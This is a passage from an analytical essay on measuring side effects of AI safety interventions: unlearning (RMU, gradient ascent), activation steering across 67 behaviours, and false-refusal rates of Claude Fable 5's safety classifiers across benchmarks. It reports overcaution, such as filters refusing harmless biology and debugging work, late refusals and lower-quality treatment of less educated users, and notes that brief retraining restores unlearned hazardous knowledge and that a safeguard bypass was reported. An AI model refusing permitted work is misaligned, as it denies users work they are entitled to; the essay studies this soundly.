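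| MMLU subject | Questions | Correct, three barely changed models | Correct after RMU | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 144 | 111 to 113 | 107 | −3 to −4 |
| Virology | 166 | 88 to 90 | 81 | −4 to −5 |
| Computer security | 100 | 79 to 82 | 58 | −21 to −24 |

The damage to computer security also appears in the larger test, but the damage to biology shrinks from 17.5 points to about four, so the smaller test's 40 biology questions badly exaggerated it. Those questions also seem to have been easier than the rest, since the unaltered model got 77.5% of them right, while the stand-ins got about 65% of the full 310. Even a well-chosen stratum can give misleading results if it contains too few questions.

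On a full run of MMLU, the 35 or so correct answers that RMU lost in these subjects would lower the average over all questions by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Ataee and Triantafillou then briefly trained the model further on 50 documents from the forget set. Its WMDP biology score went back up from 32.9% to 69.4%. In the smaller test, its scores on the adjacent biology and computer security questions returned exactly to their original 77.5% and 75.0%. RMU had apparently made both the dangerous and the harmless knowledge hard to reach without erasing either. This is a weakness in the intervention, because retraining can restore the dangerous knowledge, but it also means the side effect was reversible. People who use the model as released still lose as much as they would if the harmless knowledge had been erased.

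Where the damage appears also depends on the model. With the same settings, RMU left Qwen3 32B almost unchanged, including its dangerous knowledge, but lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the general set from 60.4% to 51.9%, which an ordinary average would have revealed. Some methods did more damage. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget texts badly, reduced Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% on the general set, which is barely better than guessing and easy to notice without an adjacent set.

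### Damage by distance from the target

An adjacent set measures damage at only one distance from the target. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage changes with distance, then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place.

They sorted passages from Wikipedia into ten clusters by topic and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, 100 sets in all. They unlearned each set separately, using two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and three methods. After each run they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters. Their main measure was the model's perplexity on a passage after unlearning divided by its perplexity before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a higher ratio means the model has become worse at predicting the passage.

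In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest on the forget set, lower in the same cluster and lowest in the other clusters. For gradient ascent on Llama the averages were 5.20, 3.80 and 2.42. Gradient ascent has no penalty for damaging retained text, which probably explains why its effects extended so far beyond the forget set. The other two methods had much smaller effects, with ratios between 1.05 and 1.65 even on the forget set.

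Perplexity can rise even when the model can still answer every question it could before, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for their test of gradient ascent on Llama.

| Questions about | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Other passages in the same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
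| Passages in other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The order is the same, but accuracy differs by less than one point between the same cluster and the others. The clusters were broad, and half had more than about 350 passages, so two passages in one cluster may be much less alike than a question about vaccines and one about making a virus more contagious. A stratum defined as "same general topic" could easily be too broad to show where damage is concentrated.

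For the predictions, Su and colleagues used a measure of how much damage leaks out of the forget set:

leakage = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value of 0 means the evaluation set was undamaged, and 1 means it was damaged as much as the forget set. Putting the averages for gradient ascent on Llama into this formula gives about 0.81 for the same cluster and 0.54 for the others. Dividing by the damage to the forget set matters because a method that hardly unlearns anything will usually have few side effects.

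The predictor uses only 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as the length and variety of the passages and the similarity of the two sets. To measure similarity, a separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, and the predictor compares the centres of the two sets. The distance between these centres was the strongest single feature. The further the evaluation set was from the forget set, the less damage the predictor predicted.

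On a topic that the predictor had never seen, the best of three statistical models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in leakage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of the three. Features other than distance also helped predict leakage from gradient ascent. In a comparison on Llama, the rank correlation between predicted and actual leakage rose from 0.43 using only features of the two centres to 0.54 using all the features. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predictor put every case in the right order.) For UNDIAL, another unlearning method, the extra features made no difference, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.59. Elsewhere in the paper, the correlations for UNDIAL are 0.86 or higher under what seems to be the same procedure, so it is hard to know how far to trust the ranking.

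Su and colleagues also raised the share of high-risk passages in the evaluation set step by step from none to all, keeping the trained predictors and the number of passages fixed. Predicted damage rose steadily for all three unlearning methods. When they instead drew passages at random, without controlling that share, the predictions stayed within a narrow band.

These were predictions, and the experiment did not measure the damage at each mix. But measured accuracy depends on the mix in the same way. If an intervention lowers accuracy by 20 points on high-risk questions and 1 point on low-risk ones, the measured loss will be about 2 points if one question in twenty is high-risk and 10.5 points if half of them are. Evaluators therefore determine the size of the measured loss when they choose the questions, usually without knowing it.

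### Changes inside the model

Accuracy on adjacent questions might also miss damage that has not yet affected any answers. Ataee and Triantafillou looked for it in the parameters. For a set of texts, they calculated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each parameter:

sensitivity of parameter *i* = average over the texts of (∂ loss / ∂*θ<sub>i</sub>*)²

A parameter has high sensitivity if a small change to it would noticeably alter the model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token, on a given set of texts. The shift is the size of the difference between the sensitivities before and after unlearning, as a percentage of the original. A selective method should produce a large shift on forget texts and a small one on adjacent texts.

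They compared these shifts with falls in accuracy for twelve unlearning methods. The table shows the five that changed Llama 3.1 8B substantially without severely damaging its general knowledge. NPO, SimNPO and DPO are forms of preference training, and Paraschou and colleagues also used DPO against gender bias. The falls in accuracy are relative, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% fall.

| Method | Internal shift, forget texts | Internal shift, adjacent texts | Fall in accuracy, target questions | Fall in accuracy, adjacent questions |
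|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 11.62% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Accuracy fell more on the target than on adjacent texts for all five methods, but the internal shift was larger on the target only for RMU. The two measures differ most for DPO, which had an internal shift of 17.82% on adjacent texts while accuracy there fell by only 6.6%.

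That 6.6% is less informative than it looks because it amounts to three questions on the small adjacent test, two in biology and one in computer security. On the full set of computer security questions, one of the two adjacent subjects, the model trained with DPO got 70 out of 100 right, compared with 79 to 82 for the barely changed models. Its biology score was nearly the same as theirs. DPO also removed very little of the dangerous knowledge, since the WMDP biology score fell only from 69.8% to 64.1%. Dividing the adjacent fall by the target fall, which is similar to the leakage measure, gives 0.71 for DPO and 0.58 for RMU. By that measure, DPO was less selective than RMU, and it looked gentle because it changed the model so little.

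RMU's apparent selectivity inside the model is also fragile, because the table's figures average biology and cybersecurity. For biology alone, the shift was 5.98% on forget texts and 6.03% on adjacent ones, so all of RMU's advantage in the table came from cybersecurity. However, a separate robustness check found a gap for biology, with a shift of 5.66% on forget texts and 4.81% on adjacent ones.

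Across the twelve methods, Ataee and Triantafillou found almost no correlation between the internal gap between forget and adjacent texts and the gap in accuracy (*r* = −0.13), and they state that their comparisons do not establish that one predicts the other. The internal measure may pick up changes that never affect an answer, or the questions may miss damage that other questions would reveal. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend using the internal measure to decide which models need further testing. That seems right, and it also means that a large internal shift alone should not count as a side effect.

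### Can an adjacent set make any method look bad?

"Target-adjacent" is a loose term, and an evaluator who dislikes a method could keep changing which questions count as adjacent until the method fails. Some of those questions might also require knowledge that the developer meant to remove. MMLU's computer security questions weren't written with WMDP in mind, and a developer could argue that the model was supposed to lose the ability to answer some of them.

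Ataee and Triantafillou's results show that the choice of adjacent texts can make a method look better or worse. On WMDP, NPO changed the model more on adjacent texts than on forget texts (12.24% against 6.06%). On MUSE-Books, where the model has to forget certain books and keep related material from the same fictional universe, the pattern reversed (0.03% against 13.29%). They attribute the contrast to how the two tests construct the adjacent set, not to any change in how the method behaves.

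They therefore set conditions that an adjacent set must meet before anyone runs the unlearning. No item may depend on information the developer asked to remove. The unaltered model must score well above chance, or its score will have no room to fall. Zephyr 7B got only 52.5% on the adjacent biology questions, compared with 77.5% for Llama, so a loss would be harder to see in Zephyr. The texts should also be measurably closer to the forget set than to general text. For WMDP, the average similarity was 0.101 between forget and adjacent texts and 0.008 between adjacent texts and WikiText, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

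These checks need only the texts and the unaltered model, so an evaluator can't adjust them to suit a particular method. The exception is deciding whether an item falls inside the scope of the removal. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that no automatic check can settle this, so someone has to read the questions and decide, preferably before knowing the results.

Su and colleagues report damage at several distances, which leaves even less room for a convenient choice because no single boundary determines the result. This approach requires a program to measure distance, however, and a different program might order the questions differently. The objection is therefore strong against an adjacent set that someone picked after seeing the scores, but weak against one fixed in advance and applied to every method. On the same adjacent questions, Adaptive-RMU lost 49.2% of its accuracy and NPO lost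 16.4%, so the set did not make every method look equally damaging.

### Side effects of steering on 67 behaviours

Steering targets a behaviour such as thoroughness, and it isn't obvious which related behaviours it might also change. Ong and colleagues therefore measured side effects across 67 behaviours they had defined, from flagging ambiguity and writing unit tests to showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards or away from each one. Steering reliably moved the intended behaviour for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67, respectively.

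They tested each direction on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The borderline requests included questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse. They generated four responses to each prompt at each of five steering strengths. Another model then scored every response for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

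For each prompt, they fitted a straight line relating the score to the steering strength. The side effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is the average slope over the prompts, multiplied by the width of the range of strengths:

effect of A on B = range of strengths × average over prompts of (change in B's score / change in strength)

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Steering one behaviour typically shifted 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest exceeded one point. Steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 in a small control experiment, so the side effects were not just due to disturbing the model.

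About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along a single axis from elaborate to terse, with initiative, examples and explanation rising or falling together. Differences in response length explained at most 19% of the effects.

The similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects, so evaluators can't rely on it to choose which behaviours to check. One reason is that side effects often depend on which behaviour in a pair the developer steers. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity has the same value whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't correctly predict both effects.

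As a safety check, some researchers compare a steering direction with the refusal direction and treat low resemblance as reassuring. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that resemblance and the measured effect on refusal.

They had more success with a method that traces the effect of steering through the model. Using only ordinary, unsteered text, they estimated how a change at the steered layer would alter a later layer, and how that would in turn affect each behaviour. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour they were measuring. Some behaviours shifted under almost any steering, so it makes sense to test those every time.

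The scores come from an AI judge, and there is little evidence that people would agree with it. A second model gave very similar rankings. But when one author rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the study's own standard for only four, including detection of harmful intent.

### Pooling the six contexts

Ong and colleagues separate the results by behaviour but average over the contexts. Suppose steering raises a model's tendency to flag risks by 0.4 points in five contexts and lowers it by 1.0 in the borderline-harmful one. The pooled effect is

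(5 × 0.4 − 1.0) / 6 ≈ +0.17

This would appear as a slight increase in caution, although the model had become much less cautious in the context where caution matters most. The result could still be significant even though the contexts disagree. If all the prompts within a context responded alike, the average would be about three standard errors above zero, enough to pass the correction. If the fall in the borderline-harmful context were 2.0 points, the average would be zero and the results would show no side effect.

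Nothing in their data shows that this happened. They checked each context separately for the behaviour they were steering, and rejected any direction that significantly moved it the wrong way in even one context. They do not report side effects by context, but they do report how reproducible such results would be. For Gemma 3 4B, they split the prompts in half, removed the average effect for each pair of behaviours and compared what was left. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.28.

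The weak correlation is what we would expect if side effects really differ between contexts but are measured noisily, with only eight prompts per context in each half. If contexts made no difference, the expected correlation would be about zero. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliability changes with test length, suggests that two complete runs with 16 new prompts per context would correlate at about 0.44, and that reaching 0.8 would take roughly 80 prompts per context. With around 128,000 responses per model, the study was large enough to measure average side effects well, but not to identify the contexts in which they occur.

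An evaluator who cares mainly about borderline-harmful requests would do better to use most of the prompts on those requests. Sixteen prompts in each of six contexts is reasonable for a general survey, but it is a poor way to find out whether a particular steering direction makes a model more willing to help with an attack.

The limits on steering strength also affect what the results cover. For each direction, Ong and colleagues used the widest range of strengths at which every sampled response passed a check for degenerate text. The check allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20% and rejected text that repeated itself too much. Restricting the intervention this way avoids the problem of discarding incoherent responses afterward, but it means that they steered least along the most disruptive directions. A developer who steers harder could see larger or different side effects. Three directions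 in Gemma 3 4B exceeded the limit by a factor of 2.5 because the researchers measured that limit only later.

### Variation from prompt to prompt

Even a single context may be too coarse a grouping, because steering directions may not generalise reliably from one prompt to another. Ong and colleagues cite two studies that found this, one by Tan, Chanin and colleagues in 2024 and one by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues in 2025.

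The later data allow a rough estimate of this variation for side effects. Ong and colleagues put the smallest effect they could detect at 0.10 to 0.12 points. With 96 prompts and a threshold of about 2.3 or 2.4 standard errors, this implies that the effects on individual prompts had a standard deviation of around 0.4 to 0.5 points, about twice the median significant effect. If the effects were normally distributed, a side effect of median size would go in the opposite direction on about three prompts in ten.

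Some of that spread comes from randomness in the responses, since each slope is estimated from only 20, so the true share is probably lower. More responses per prompt would help separate this randomness from real differences between prompts. Prompts that consistently move the wrong way are worth reading together, because they may share a feature that none of the six contexts captures.

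## False refusals and the choice of denominator

The side effects of a safety filter are mostly false refusals. Developers usually describe these with a rate, which would ideally be

false refusal rate = harmless requests refused, blocked or downgraded / all harmless requests.

Nobody knows either number in live traffic, because that would require judging every request correctly, and a developer who could do that would already have a perfect filter. Companies instead measure how often the filter triggers, as a share of users, sessions, requests or tokens, and these shares can differ enormously for the same filter.

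Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 20 of them biologists, and each user starts ten sessions a month. The biologists send 20 requests per session and the others send five. All the requests are harmless. The filter blocks one biology request in ten, at random, and nothing else.

| Unit | Total | With a block | Share of all | Share among biologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 53,000 | 400 | 0.8% | 10% |
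| Sessions | 10,000 | 176 | 1.8% | 88% |
| Users | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 100% |

The company could truthfully report that the filter interferes with 0.8% of requests, even though every biologist on the service would have had a request blocked. If each of *k* requests in a session independently has probability *q* of being blocked, the chance of at least one block is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which for the biologists is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%. The same formula shows why filters often interrupt AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. A filter that wrongly triggers at one step in 1,000 will interrupt about 18% of tasks with 200 steps. In practice, blocks tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the share of sessions with a block is smaller than the formula predicts.

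One of Fable 5's safeguards limited the model's help with developing large language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Both shares are small, but if those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affects roughly 30% or more of what they send. The share is lower if they are heavy users. At first users could not see when this safeguard was active, so a count of visible fallbacks would have missed it. Anthropic soon changed it to a visible fallback.

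### Tests made of harmless prompts

A test set has a known denominator because its makers know which prompts are harmless. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a Python process?" OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote to sound harmful, including a hard subset of about 1,000. Both also include harmful prompts, 200 in XSTest and 600 in OR-Bench, because a model that complied with everything would otherwise look ideal.

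A refusal rate on either test is a poor estimate of how often users will be refused, because the prompts were chosen for sounding dangerous. A model that refused all 25 prompts in one XSTest group and answered the rest would have a refusal rate of 10%, but a user could get anything from no refusals to almost all refusals, depending on how often they write that kind of prompt. These tests are better for comparing models, or one model before and after refusal training.

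Benchmarks designed to measure false refusals also consist of single prompts. Fable's classifiers may trigger halfway through a long task, so evaluators had to look for false refusals in benchmarks designed for other purposes.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tested the model before release, recorded a fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Most of these tasks were science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of professional office work.

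Other figures were much higher. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the model, for a rate of 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are compatible, because an overall fallback rate, like a pooled score, is a weighted mean of the rates for each topic. If a filter diverts almost everything in a few topics and almost nothing elsewhere, its overall rate is close to the combined weight of those topics. The 8% from Artificial Analysis therefore mainly measures how much biology, chemistry and cybersecurity its index contains, and Anthropic's 5% depends on what its customers were doing in June. A biologist could learn very little from either figure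 about how often the filter would divert their own requests.

A bare count is even harder to interpret. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark in which a model directs a team of other models, recorded 124 fallbacks during its run of Fable 5. They were concentrated in a single scenario about network security and personal data, but a reader who saw only the count could think the problem was widespread. The scenario also stalled because of an unrelated software fault, so the researchers ran Opus 4.8 directly in Fable's place. Opus completed only one of the six rounds, and this result lowered Fable's score.

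### Scoring a refusal as a failure

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged questions. Developers using the API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's help pages. An evaluator using the API can therefore let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged questions or score them as failures.

According to *The Batch*, Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On the Vals Index, the company's summary of its main benchmarks, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. (Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the first as 75.15%.) On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th.

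If the two GPQA scores come from the same run, they also show roughly how many questions the filter diverted to Opus 4.8. Fable answered 55.56% of the questions correctly without help, and Opus correctly answered another 37.6%, so the filter diverted between 37.6% and 44.4% of them. Opus must therefore have answered at least about 85% of the diverted questions correctly.

The index probably changed so little because it didn't include GPQA, rather than because other benchmarks diluted GPQA's drop. Counting refusals as failures cannot raise any score, so if GPQA, which fell by 37.62 points, had weight *w* in the index, the index must have fallen by at least 37.62*w* points. It fell by 0.22 points, so GPQA had at most 0.6% of the weight. An index with almost no biology or chemistry will stay nearly the same whatever a filter does to those subjects.

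Both GPQA scores are accurate, but for different users. A developer who had not set up a fallback would have got correct answers to 55.56% of the questions, and a subscriber using Anthropic's app about 93%. Neither score measures how much worse the filtered system is than the unfiltered model. To measure that, an evaluator would need to put the same questions to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could make this comparison, but independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5.

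GPQA would be a poor test for this purpose anyway, because Opus 4.8 does so well on it that a downgrade lowers the score only a little. The drop is larger on tasks where the weaker model struggles. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, but Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis published only the blended score of 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8 alone. The blended score includes Opus's answers to 9% of the questions, and counting those questions as failures would lower it to between 44% and 53%. If Opus did as well on them as on the whole exam, the result would be about 49%, still higher than Opus's own score.

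### Agents' Last Exam

The published rates on one benchmark are inconsistent with each other. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks, such as building an animated 3D figure or choosing between two radiologists' readings of a chest X-ray. Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed 22.0%.

*The Batch* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. If *x* is the share of diverted tasks, the overall rate should be

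22.8(1 − *x*) + 17.6*x* = 22.0, so *x* ≈ 0.15.

Given the rounding in the three percentages, the share of tasks diverted could be anywhere from about 13% to 17%. It could not be 35%, because the overall pass rate would then be 21.0%.

The paper's results table does not separate diverted tasks from the rest, but it helps identify the denominators. The benchmark has 152 different tasks at three levels of difficulty. The levels have 67, 55 and 38 tasks, which add up to 160 because some tasks appear in more than one level. On the middle level, Fable 5 passed 20.9% of the 55 tasks, or 11.5, and the half can only come from averaging repeated runs. The overall pass rate of 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 of the 152 tasks.

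Now suppose that the split came from a single run. There is only one way to divide 152 tasks into two groups that gives both 22.8% and 17.6%:

| Tasks | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 101 | 23 | 22.8% |
| Opus 4.8 involved | 51 | 9 | 17.6% |
| All | 152 | 32 | 21.1% |

In this reconstruction, the filter diverted 33.6% of the tasks, close to the reported 35%, and the 22.0% figure differs from 21.1% because it averages in other runs. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but it is more plausible than a diversion rate of 15%, which nobody reported.

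With so few passes, the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% could easily be due to chance. Even a larger gap would not measure the harm from the filter, because the diverted tasks may have been harder to begin with. A better comparison would run Fable unfiltered on the same 51 tasks.

Anyone repeating the analysis has to search the log for the switches, because Claude Code recorded each one in a separate entry and not in the answer. The benchmark has also changed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks and a top pass rate of 45.9%, which is not directly comparable with June's scores.

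### A stricter filter in July

Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government then imposed export controls on the model, three days after its launch. Anthropic suspended the model and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

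Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, reran its benchmarks and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. APEX-SWE covers software engineering and has two parts, Integration and Observability. Observability involves diagnosing faults from the records that software produces as it runs. The overall June figure for APEX-SWE below is the mean of the two parts. APEX-Agents covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting.

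| Test | June | July | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| APEX-SWE, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Observability accounts for about nine tenths of the fall on APEX-SWE. An engineer using the model to find out why a server kept crashing would have noticed a large decline, but a law firm would not have noticed any. Mercor does not say how many requests the classifier diverted, so the evidence that it caused the fall is the timing and the kind of task affected. Both are consistent with Anthropic's warning about debugging.

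Mercor reports a second pass rate for APEX-Agents besides the 43.6%. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) states that Fable solved 246 of the 480 tasks across four runs, which is 51%. This higher figure apparently counts a task as solved if any of the four runs succeeded. A filter that blocked a task on some runs but not others would lower the 43.6% figure but might leave the 51% figure unchanged.

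### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to let through more questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. How much difference a customer noticed depended on what else was triggering the filter. If biology causes a share *b* of all fallbacks and the others stay the same, the total falls by 0.85*b*. On an app where people mostly ask about symptoms and homework, biology might cause 80% of fallbacks, and the total would fall by 68%. For programmers whose fallbacks are 10% biology and 90% cybersecurity, it would fall by 8.5%. (These shares are invented.)

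The 85% figure also doesn't measure the fall in false refusals, because it includes fallbacks that were correct. Suppose that 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks before the change were for work that Anthropic still means to block, and that the 85 fallbacks the change removed were all for harmless requests. False refusals then fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%. The filter could have improved more than the headline figure suggests, though a virologist whose work is still blocked would see no improvement.

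### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives scores with fallback-assisted tasks counted normally and counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowers the Vals Index from 67.87% to 66.85% and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.02% to 79.03%. The largest change is on SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Vals AI reports that 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench involved a fallback.

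| SRE Bench tasks | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |
| With a fallback | 195 | 32 | 16.4% |
| All, fallbacks counted normally | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |
| All, fallbacks counted as failures | 262 | 28 | 10.7% |

The same run gives a pass rate of 42%, 23% or 11%, depending on the denominator and how fallbacks are treated. The 42% covers only the tasks on which the filter did not intervene, which may well be the easier ones. A company choosing a model to manage its servers should use the 23% if it has a fallback and the 11% if it does not.

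For this release, Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks served about 4% of output tokens across its index. The June figure was 8%, but it counted tasks, so the two figures don't show that fallbacks halved. If diverted tasks use half as many tokens as the average task, 8% of tasks would amount to 4% of tokens. A short science question may well use less than half as many tokens as a long coding task. The index had also replaced some of its tests since June.

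The new model was much less useful to biologists than either figure suggests. On the day of its release, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested it in 10,552 attempts at biology tasks. The model answered 7 tasks out of 100 on TxBench-PP, a drug development benchmark, and refused all of LatchBio's long tasks. Because it answered so few tasks, and those might not have been typical, LatchBio had trouble telling whether it was any better at biology than Opus 5.

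Refusals also depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with the Pi harness and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi. A refusal rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, filter and harness, and evaluators who name only the model omit a factor that can nearly triple the rate.

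Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. A late refusal loses the researcher the work in progress as well as the answer, but it is counted the same as an immediate refusal.

### Which refusals are mistakes

Anthropic intended to block some of the requests that the model refused in LatchBio's tests. The model nearly always refused tasks about how viruses escape immunity or how microbes resist drugs. It also refused some tasks with less obvious risk, such as working out how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused questions about zebrafish or mice.

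Anthropic calls work dual-use if it could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Growing a virus, for example, may be a step towards a live vaccine or a weapon. After the August update, Anthropic still had Fable 5 pass virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model. A well-intentioned vaccine researcher loses as much from this deliberate block as from a mistaken one, but a better classifier would not remove it, because the classifier is working as designed. The remedy would be a way for Anthropic to establish who is asking.

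Anthropic has published a list that makes the distinction easier to apply in cybersecurity by sorting requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers should block the first two. Debugging and log analysis are on the benign list, so if the July classifier caused the fall in Mercor's Observability score, those blocks were false refusals by Anthropic's definition. Low-risk dual use is less clear, because Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin", which also blocks some benign requests.

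Blocks in the safety margin are deliberate in one sense, since Anthropic chose the width of the margin knowing that it would catch harmless requests. The reasoning resembles a standard calculation in decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *F* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

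*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If *H* is 10,000 times *F*, the filter should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all of its blocks could then be false refusals even if the threshold is correct.

Anthropic argues that *H* is enormous in biology. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they could not get elsewhere, and it notes that such people can disguise their requests as ordinary research. It also argues that the alternative to a broad filter was delaying the whole model by weeks or months, which would have hurt users in every other field.

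This is a reasonable case for a broad filter at launch, but it does not show that the filter was as narrow as it could have been. The August update suggests it could have been narrower, since Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research while letting through far more benign questions. *F* also varies from user to user. Someone who asks about a blood test loses little when Opus 5 answers instead, whereas a drug developer may lose the only model good enough for the job. Using one average value of *F* for both hides the developer's loss, just as a pooled score hides a loss in a small stratum.

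### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Two people can also get different responses to the same question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short invented user biographies before ordinary multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus, a much older Anthropic model, refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The questions were harmless, so these were false refusals.

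If such users sent 5% of the questions and everyone else had the lower refusal rate, the overall rate would be about 4.0%. That is 0.4 points above the lower rate, a difference few developers would investigate. Benchmarks normally leave out any description of the user, which gives these groups a weight of zero. The effect may be quite different in size in current models, and real users seldom introduce themselves so explicitly. But an evaluator can easily test for it with a paired evaluation that repeats the same harmless prompts and changes only the description of the user.

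Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program deliberately makes refusals depend on identity by giving verified professionals in the field access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. A verified and an unverified biologist can now send the same request and face different filters, so the refusal rate for biologists also depends on what share of them are verified.

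## Harm that slicing invents

Unlearning, steering and filters often do their damage in a few places, so evaluators have good reason to divide results finely. But scores in small strata also move by chance. Suppose an intervention has no real effect on any of MMLU's 57 subjects, and an evaluator calls a change significant if its *p*-value is under 0.05. (The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the intervention had no effect.) If the subjects are independent, the probability of at least one significant change is

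1 − 0.95<sup>57</sup> ≈ 95%.

On average, there would be 2.85 significant changes. About half would be gains, but the probability of at least one significant fall is still 76%.

### How precise a small stratum is

Ten MMLU subjects have 100 questions each. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of a score on 100 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, which gives a 95% margin of ±12.7 points. An evaluator who used different questions before and after the intervention could not distinguish a 10-point fall from no change.

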